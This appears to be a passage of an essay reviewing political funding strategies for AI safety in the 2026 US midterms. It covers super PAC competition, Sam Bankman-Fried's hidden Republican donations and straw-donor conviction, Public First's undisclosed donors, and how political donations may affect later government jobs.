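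danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, takes a more favorable view of conflict between two networks. When both sides spend heavily, voters hear more about AI, and politicians then have more reason to follow voters than donors. Since most voters want more regulation, the safety side should benefit even if the industry outspends it. Leicht, by contrast, reports that the fighting has led some politicians to avoid the subject. The midterms gave some support to both of them. Democrats campaigned heavily against the technology industry in the autumn, but some of them had been afraid to do so in the spring.

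They mostly agree that spending more on the same race brings diminishing returns. danieleth notes that a campaign's first ads, which tell voters who the candidate is, do more than later ads aimed at people who already know. Leicht similarly argues that a modest group can find a message that a few politicians are willing to adopt, but that beyond this point more money mostly goes into trying to win elections, where even $19 million was not enough to elect Bores. This supports spreading money over more races and more kinds of politicians, though a large network could do that too.

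Small organizations have serious drawbacks too. Leicht says a new group needs experienced people with good reputations in Washington, some record of past spending, and time to test its messages. Few people have that experience, and he worries that grifters will collect money from donors they take to be "gullible nerds". Separate groups also duplicate work. If 20 groups each needed a hypothetical $1 million a year for staff and lawyers, they would spend $20 million a year before buying any ads.

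Leicht suggests that donors announce now what they would like to fund, to give experienced operatives a reason to start building groups. He also wants existing philanthropies to pay for early polling and look for founders. But 20 groups funded by the same few hundred AI company employees may still look like one network to a hostile reporter. The plan would work better if some of the donors were conservatives with no connection to those companies.

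### Safe seats, a single issue and education

Primaries in safe seats let a donor influence who enters Congress without taking a seat from either party. danieleth argues that money has more effect in primaries than in general elections. Members from safe seats also tend to stay in Congress longer, and Astral Codex Ten notes that they can pass donations to colleagues in return for help winning leadership positions.

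This approach is easy to overrate because a group that backs the likely winner in a safe seat can almost always claim a victory. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that crypto and AI super PACs won every race that was never in doubt, but most of their money in competitive races went to losing candidates. The useful primaries are the uncertain ones. Even a seat that looks safe after the primary may not be, as Public First learned in Alabama.

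According to Stan, AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, or about $1.2 million per seat. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. He had little reason to exaggerate the failure, because he runs OpenAI, whose president helped fund one of the super PAC networks.

A donor who keeps to a single issue can support a conservative Republican and a progressive Democrat without contradiction. However, that donor may lose potential allies, since unions, child safety groups and environmentalists may expect help with their own causes in return for their support. themayadecline would accept that exchange, arguing that laws on chatbots in schools or on lost jobs also limit the power of AI companies. But those laws might not restrict the most dangerous models, and alliances with such groups helped tie environmentalists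 so closely to Democrats.

Education avoids some of the risks of spending on elections, since a group that explains AI risk to Republicans doesn't have to oppose any of them. The experiments on persuasion give some reason for optimism, because arguments often work even on people who know their party's leader disagrees. But most voters already want more regulation, so making the issue matter to them may achieve more than persuading them. Hiscott and Hendrycks cite a poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. More people named other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. The question also combined AI with data centers, so the result shows little about voters' concern over catastrophic risk.

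### Bankman-Fried's hidden Republican donations

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, gave to both parties in the 2022 elections but hid his donations to Republicans. He openly donated about $40 million to Democrats, making him their second-largest donor after George Soros, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried says he donated just as many millions to Republicans* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022). After FTX collapsed that November, he told an interviewer that he had given Republicans about the same amount. "All my Republican donations were dark", he said, meaning the public couldn't see who had made them. He said he had hidden them because reporters were liberal and would have been outraged.

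Nobody has confirmed the full amount Bankman-Fried says he gave to Republicans. *SBF says he secretly donated to Republicans as much as Democrats* (Mendoza, 2022) quotes his claim to have been the party's third-largest donor, but Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that $40 million would have put him fifth. Ryan Salame, another FTX executive, spent about $20 million in support of Republicans, according to Fortune (2022). Even if all of that was Bankman-Fried's money, it would account for only about half of the $40 million he claimed.

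Some of the concealment was illegal. Salame pleaded guilty to making unlawful political contributions and admitted he had been a "straw donor", someone who gives another person's money under their own name (West Hawaii Today's *Top FTX executive sentenced to 7 1/2 years in prison* (2024)). According to *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), he and his co-conspirators made more than 300 unlawful contributions worth tens of millions of dollars. They wanted to improve Bankman-Fried's standing in Washington and win favor with politicians who could help pass laws he wanted.

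Secret donations do little to help a donor avoid a partisan label, because people can only count the donations they know about. In 2022 Bankman-Fried therefore looked like an ordinary Democratic donor, and critics of Anthropic were still citing his support for Biden three years later. His hidden gifts might have won him some private goodwill among Republicans, but only if the recipients knew where the money came from.

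His collapse hurt recipients in both parties. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, and Representative Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican, were among those who returned his money or promised to. Hern got help from Public First in 2026, so the experience didn't put him off all technology donors. But Astral Codex Ten says that people connected to FTX had led AI safety's early political efforts, and that the scandal "poisoned the well" for later ones. Funding both parties doesn't protect against a scandal about the donor, which is another reason not to depend on a single donor.

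### Public First's unnamed donors

Public First can legally keep its donors secret, but doing so has drawn criticism. In spring 2026, Transformer calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unnamed donors to its super PACs. The money could not have come from Anthropic's gift, which the group can't spend on elections. Transformer found the secrecy awkward for an organization that wants AI companies to be more transparent.

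Transformer noted that Leading the Future's super PAC disclosed all its donors, although the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, did not. Even disclosed donations can obscure who is behind them. Greg Brockman donates personally, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the elections. The AI company Perplexity can't spend on federal elections because it is a government contractor, but a separate entity called Perplex AI gave Leading the Future $100,000.

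Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had given Public First $500,000 and was then its largest disclosed individual donor. He told Transformer that passing money through a nonprofit "seems pretty standard" and that he had donated to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Transformer accepted that the practice was common and that transparency has different purposes for AI models and political donors. People need information about models to judge whether they are dangerous, and about donors to judge who is influencing politicians.

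Secrecy also makes it harder for a group to look bipartisan. If some of Public First's donors are Republicans, publishing their names would be good evidence that AI safety isn't just a Democratic cause. While the names stay secret, opponents can guess that all the donors are Democrats, and the group can't easily prove them wrong. But disclosure has risks too. Ads from outside groups seem to persuade people less once they learn who paid for them, and some donors would probably stop giving if the group named them.

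### Donors who might want a government job

People who work on AI safety have a personal reason to care about disclosure, because donations to candidates can be public and an administration may check them before hiring. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* describes a person who missed out on a fairly important political appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The essay's author is a technical worker who consulted about seven people in policy, so its claims are informed guesses and secondhand stories.

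The risk that a political donation will hurt someone's chances of a federal job depends on the job. About 4,000 federal positions are political appointments, and administrations openly look for loyalty when filling them. Most of the other 2.4 million or so are civil service jobs, for which it is illegal to consider donations. The author suspects that the Trump administration sometimes considers them anyway, and guesses that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes it about 20 percent harder to get a civil service job. Technical jobs without leadership duties seem to be affected least. A known connection to effective altruism or AI safety may currently be a bigger obstacle than party affiliation.

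According to the essay, officials won't regard donors as neutral just because they give to both parties. The author thinks someone who has given to Democrats might need to give about five times as much to Republicans and explain what changed their mind. One reader suggested that if enough people gave to both parties over a single issue, officials would learn to recognize such donors and stop treating the donations as disloyal. The author doubted this would become common enough, because most people care more about their party than about any one issue.

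The essay instead recommends that people who might want political appointments give only to the party they would work for. If some AI safety donors gave only to Democrats and others only to Republicans, both parties would get money and each donor could still work for one of them. Legal donation limits make this less efficient. Suppose two donors each have $14,000 and can give each candidate up to $7,000. If both donors give to the best candidate in each party, those two candidates get $14,000 apiece. If one donor gives only to Democrats and the other only to Republicans, the best and second-best candidates in each party get $7,000 apiece.

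Donors who want privacy could also give to a 501(c)(4), though the author thinks this is at least five times less effective in most cases than giving directly to a campaign. The author also warns against too much caution. If everyone who understood AI safety avoided donating in case they someday wanted a government job, the politicians who had taken risks for the cause would face the industry's super PACs without their help. The author expects the government to need only one to five very senior AI safety experts in important positions, and thinks most technical researchers will never have a good reason to work there.
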